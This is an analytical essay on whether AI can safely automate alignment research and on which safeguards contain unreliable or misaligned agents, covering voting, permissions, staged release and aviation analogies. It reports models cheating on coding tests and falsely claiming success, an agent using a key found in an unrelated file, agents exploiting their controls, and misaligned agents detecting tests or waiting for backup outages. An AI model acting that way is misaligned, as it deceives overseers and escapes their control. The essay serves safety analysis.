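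Some errors in AI's work are still easy to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. They expect the remaining errors to become harder to find, partly because developers train models on human approval. For example, after an AI writes 100 safety papers, developers might train it to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which could leave the mistakes that reviewers miss.

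| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that are wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 21 | 1 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 9 | 9 |

The training has removed two thirds of the errors. But the reviewers now reject only one paper in 100 and may conclude that the other 99 are sound, when nine of them are wrong.

AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it can detect that it is being tested, so its good behavior is weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. The mistake takes seconds to correct, but a reviewer concentrating on the statistics might never look at the file name.

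A safety assessment can be wrong even when every paper behind it is careful about its own uncertainty, because the papers may share a false assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in 10 million. If they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in 20. Papers written by copies of one model are more likely to share such an assumption.

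### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check a large part of alignment research. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improves | Raising a benchmark score |
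| Normal science | Test predictions against data, or check the mathematics | Measuring whether a training method makes a model cheat less |
| Conceptual research | Think about it | Deciding whether a safety argument covers every serious danger |

Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith proposes automating that part first and using it to improve the tools for checking the rest of the research. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments on whether models that behave well on tasks people can grade also behave well on tasks people can't grade. His first aim is an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, which should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

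Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. This plan relies on transfer, one of the main weaknesses of a brittle system. People can score predictions, and models are getting better at making them. In TasteVal, models have closed about half the gap between a naive forecast and the best possible one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will only get better at predicting the results of bad tests.

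Carlsmith takes some comfort from evaluation being a problem in other fields too, because the problem should also slow the automation of research into more capable AI, and companies will spend heavily to solve it. However, he points out that capabilities research has more scores to optimise than alignment research, so it may speed up first. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought this difference might be impossible to remove, because companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement and may allow no second attempt. TasteVal's results are consistent with that concern, since they show rapid progress on the kind of research that is easiest to score.

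### Human researchers make mistakes too

Human research is also full of errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and Bowkis and colleagues cite psychology as a field where researchers have been slow to correct mistakes. Carlsmith adds that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of stronger systems while people do all the safety research without it, the safety research may not be finished in time. Unreliable AI should therefore be compared with the safety research that people could complete in time without AI, and it could easily improve on that.

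Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make these mistakes, but doubt that safety research can correct them in the usual way. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory, and believing in it had done little harm. But a company that wrongly concludes a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. This objection is strongest for future systems that could do irreversible harm. With today's models, companies have usually been able to study a failure and try again.

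Checking work is also often easier than producing it. This is plainly true of a Lean proof, and of a software fault that a reviewer can reproduce. It is less true when a reviewer has to find what is missing. If a safety argument lists six ways that a model could evade its monitors and shows that each is blocked, a reviewer can check these fairly quickly, but noticing a seventh may take as much insight as writing the argument did.

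AI reviewers can help most with erratic errors. They can help much less when every copy of a model makes the same mistake, such as treating a poor test as a measure of deception. In TasteVal, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating and found none in the final submissions of Opus 5.5 or the other leading models. The researchers manually checked every submission the auditor flagged, but this could not reveal cheating the auditor had missed.

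Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of review. One team would have an AI hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI's help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the exercise would show which kinds the reviewers miss.

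## Which safeguards work, and what if AI becomes more reliable?

A safeguard that works well against one kind of failure may do nothing against another. For example, an agent that handles a firm's refunds might occasionally pay the wrong amount at random, overpay every customer who used a voucher, or divert money and hide the fact.

| Safeguard | Random errors | Consistent errors | Deliberate concealment |
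|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Cap the damage | Cap the damage | Cap the damage unless the agent gets around them |
| Reversible actions and separate backups | Repair errors that people notice | Help, but damage may build up first | Help only after discovery |
| Repeated runs with voting | Very effective | No effect | Little effect if every run has the same aim |
| Different models checking each other | Effective | Partly effective | Partly effective |
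| Abstaining when unsure | Effective if the agent can sense its errors | Little effect | No effect |
| Staged release | Reveals common errors | Reveals errors that the trial cases trigger | Little effect if the agent waits |
| Better training goals | Little effect | Effective if a bad goal is the cause | May remove the motive or teach better hiding |

### Limiting the damage

Limiting an agent's permissions works even if no one knows why the agent fails. If the firm's payment system caps the agent at $500 per refund and $20,000 per day, the agent can lose at most $20,000 a day. The daily cap matters because an agent could split one large payment into many small ones. The OCC, a US bank regulator, tells its examiners that a simple program with authority to start payments can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting (OCC, 2026).

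Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The restrictions have to be in software the agent cannot override. They also have to cover anything the agent can find, since the PocketOS agent used a powerful key it found in an unrelated file.

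Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. If the firm holds each refund for a day, it can cancel a wrong one that someone notices in that time. Customers will complain if they receive too little but probably not if they receive too much, so the voucher error could continue for months. Backups need their own credentials so that a command that destroys the data cannot also destroy the copies.

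### Voting

Suppose the agent only has to approve or reject each claim, and each run is wrong 10% of the time. The firm runs it three times and takes the majority decision. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two runs are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three runs make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the firm has paid three times as much for no improvement.

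Most agents are probably somewhere in between. In the middle column of the next table, something misleads every run on 5% of claims, and the other errors are independent. Each run is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The last two rows show what happens if the firm acts only on unanimous decisions and sends the other claims to a person.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
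|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three runs are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Runs disagree, so a person decides | 27% | 14% | 0% |

In the middle case, adding runs cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%. When all errors are shared, the person never sees a claim, and every wrong decision is unanimous.

Having a model reason before it answers can make it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two downloadable Qwen3 models eight times on each problem, with reasoning on and off. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. But the models also made fewer errors. Choosing the most common answer still closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to a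 perfect score with or without reasoning, at least for these fairly small models.

Attempts to improve on simple voting have been disappointing. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but this never clearly beat a plain majority in 280 combinations of method, model and test. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that trying to make runs less alike by assigning each one a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards, did not work either.

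### Second opinions from other models

Models from different developers also share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The vote may have scored below the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it.

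Adding weaker models to a panel of checkers can help, because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable ones. When five small models joined a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did even better, so a firm cannot choose its checkers only by how independent their errors are.

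A second model may also catch an agent that is hiding something, since it probably doesn't share the agent's aim, but it still has to find the evidence. For refunds, an ordinary program that compares the agent's reports with the bank's records may be a better check than another language model, because it is unlikely to misread a claim in the same way as the agent.

### Abstention, staged release and training goals

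An agent that abstains hands a task to a person when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues count this as a success. Developers who count it as a failure will train agents not to do it. But abstention relies on discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton study was barely better than guessing at this. High confidence can even indicate a wrong answer. In one of the models Althoubi tested, a high probability on the final answer suggested that the answer was right when reasoning was turned off, but wrong when reasoning was turned on.

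With staged release, a firm gives the agent a small share of the work first and expands its use if all goes well. A trial of 200 claims will probably reveal a failure that affects 1% of claims, but probably not one that affects 0.1%. The trial will reveal a consistent error with vouchers if some customers used them, but not an error triggered by next year's tax form. An agent hiding a wrong aim can behave well until the trial ends.

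Better training goals address the cause of some consistent errors. If an agent overpays because its training rewarded high customer ratings, rewarding correct payments instead should help. Better goals will do little about occasional slips by an agent that already has the right goal. They may remove a dishonest agent's reason to hide things, but if the new reward depends on what overseers see, training may also teach the agent to hide things better.

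### What aviation and nuclear power do

Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as an example of how other industries handle rare disasters. It applies to each way an aircraft can fail, and not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall objective is less than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total:

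10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

One aircraft would have to fly for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion per hour. So engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, the rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. Two copies of an AI model would probably share far more than 1% of their failures.

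Regulators use design principles as well as numbers. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular since replaced by a newer version, advised designers to assume that further failures could follow the first on the same flight. It also warned that a single safety technique is seldom adequate.

The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, has used a goal of one accident with core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this goal would average one such accident a century. Under NRC policy, safety goals are not limits. Because estimates of accident frequency are uncertain, the NRC also requires defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection.

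Pan and colleagues give several reasons why such figures are hard to establish for AI. There is no agreed definition of a failure. Firms seldom record how many tasks their agents attempt, so nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. And evidence about a system may no longer hold after someone changes its model, instructions or tools. If a developer updates a model every three months, a firm that handles 1,000 claims a day will process about 90,000 between updates. Even if none failed, that would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 30,000. A general-purpose agent also receives requests that nobody tested, whereas engineers can specify the conditions in which an aircraft part has to work.

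Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, their blog post about the Princeton study, that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. Across a million refunds, the lower rate would mean 1,000 failures and the higher rate 10. This target is a judgement about what people could tolerate, and unlike aviation's targets, it does not distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones.

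### What Princeton asked for, and what followed

In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). One came from Princeton University. Its *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), signed by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two others, argues that an unreliable agent is a security problem even if nobody attacks it. For example, an airline's agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five is not enforcing the airline's policy.

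They asked the government for standard reliability tests, better quality control of benchmarks, and guidance on how reliable agents should be in different kinds of work. They suggested that firms set reliability thresholds that agents must meet before leaving the test environment, and that firms retest the agents regularly. They also proposed ways to undo an agent's actions and a system like aviation's that lets people report safety problems anonymously.

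The government has since adopted some of these ideas, but only as advice. In May, NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents. These include limiting agents' access, preparing clean copies for recovery, and notifying the government of incidents. The document refers to "super intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI in general.

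OCC's framework for bank examiners, which followed in November, suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. This is close to what the Princeton group wanted. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that OCC did not intend to create enforceable standards. So neither the October practices nor the bank framework obliges a firm to meet a reliability threshold. NIST also has an initiative on standards for agents, which covers methods of testing their performance and resilience. The law firm Pillsbury thinks it could eventually influence what regulators expect. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still listed sharing information about incidents as future work.

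### If reliability rises quickly

An agent's reliability could improve suddenly, even if most of its abilities improve gradually. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) describes a model in which an agent has to complete every step of a job, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on four steps but only 30% of the time on the fifth completes the job about 30% of the time. If an update raises the fifth step to 99%, the agent completes the job almost 99% of the time. Coey also warns that by the time an AI's worst ability matches a person's, its other abilities will be far beyond human level. People who judge AI by its silliest mistakes may therefore notice the change late.

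Rabanser and colleagues expect slower progress. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge they could be wrong. Both views may be right for different jobs, since a job with one weak step can improve much faster than a job with many.

A fast improvement is risky because the new agent works under arrangements made for the old one. A firm might have let an unreliable agent read all the firm's files and start payments because staff reviewed everything it did. As the agent improves, the firm reviews less of its work but has no obvious reason to restrict its access. An update can then replace the model overnight and leave all the permissions in place.

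In the voting table, the share of claims that reach a person falls from 27% to zero as errors go from independent to shared, although each run is wrong as often as before. A manager who sees fewer disagreements may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved and dismiss the reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen in practice, since the more accurate models they tested also shared more of their errors.

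A good accident record can show that an agent does its job well, but it is also weak evidence about the agent's aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a wrong aim, and it then handles 10,000 refunds without a problem. If the aim would have caused visible trouble in one refund in 1,000, the clean record cuts the chance that the model has it to about 0.0005%. But if the model would act on the aim only when it had much more power, a clean record is equally likely with or without the aim, so the chance is still 10%.

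After each major update, firms can reduce this risk by resetting the agent's permissions, repeating the staged release and keeping some reviewers whose workload does not depend on how often the agent's runs produce different results. These steps cost money just when the agent seems to need less supervision, so firms under competitive pressure may skip them.

### Would accident controls contain a misaligned agent?

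The opposing view is that institutions built to contain accidents will also help against misaligned agents. A spending cap stops a large payment whether the agent misread the claim or wanted the money. NIST, NSA and CISA define the incidents their practices cover as significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits, whatever the agent was trying to do. Investigators can therefore shut an agent down before settling whether it was confused or deceptive. Years of practice at this would leave the world much better prepared for a misaligned agent than if it had never had to stop an AI.

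This is largely right, but a misaligned agent can choose when to act. Suppose a backup system is out of order 1% of the time. An accidental deletion has a 1% chance of happening during an outage, but an agent that wants the data gone and can see the backup's status can wait for one. The backup therefore prevents 99% of accidental losses but may do little to prevent deliberate ones.

Accident controls therefore need some strengthening before they can contain an agent that works against them. The agent should not be able to see or change the backups, logs or monitors. The October practices partly address this by advising developers to secure the monitors and to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their controls. That advice came after agents had exploited such weak points, which supports the view that responding to accidents builds useful defences.

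### Which problem should come first?

People who would prioritize preventing accidents argue that accidents are already happening, and that each one shows what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and think society has neglected resilience. People who would prioritize the risk from coherent misaligned agents reply that firms already have a commercial reason to prevent accidents, while an AI that hides its aims well causes no losses until late. The AI Futures Project doubts that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. But firms bear only part of the harm their agents do, so their commercial reason to prevent accidents is weaker than this reply suggests.

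Much of the disagreement is about how much warning people will get. If misaligned agents stay clumsy for many years, work on accidents will also expose their aims, and researchers can respond. But if agents become reliable within two years and research on hidden aims takes five, researchers who wait for a clear failure will start too late. Nobody can estimate well how long either will take, which is a reason to start research on hidden aims now, even if accidents do more harm today.

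The two groups can agree to fund many of the same safeguards. Limited permissions, separate backups, logs that the agent cannot alter, tested ways to shut it down, and investigations of near misses all help against both problems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, answered the same NIST request as the Princeton group. Both responses drew on real incidents and called attention to society's resilience.

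Other measures each help mainly with either accidents or harmful aims. Voting and better calibration reduce accidents but reveal little about an agent's aims. Tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, and methods for reading its internal activity, may reveal aims but will not stop an honest agent from misreading a claim. Training an agent to be more consistent prevents accidents, but it can increase the risk from harmful aims because it also makes the agent better at carrying out a long plan. A developer that makes an agent more consistent therefore needs stronger evidence about the agent's aims before giving it more access.
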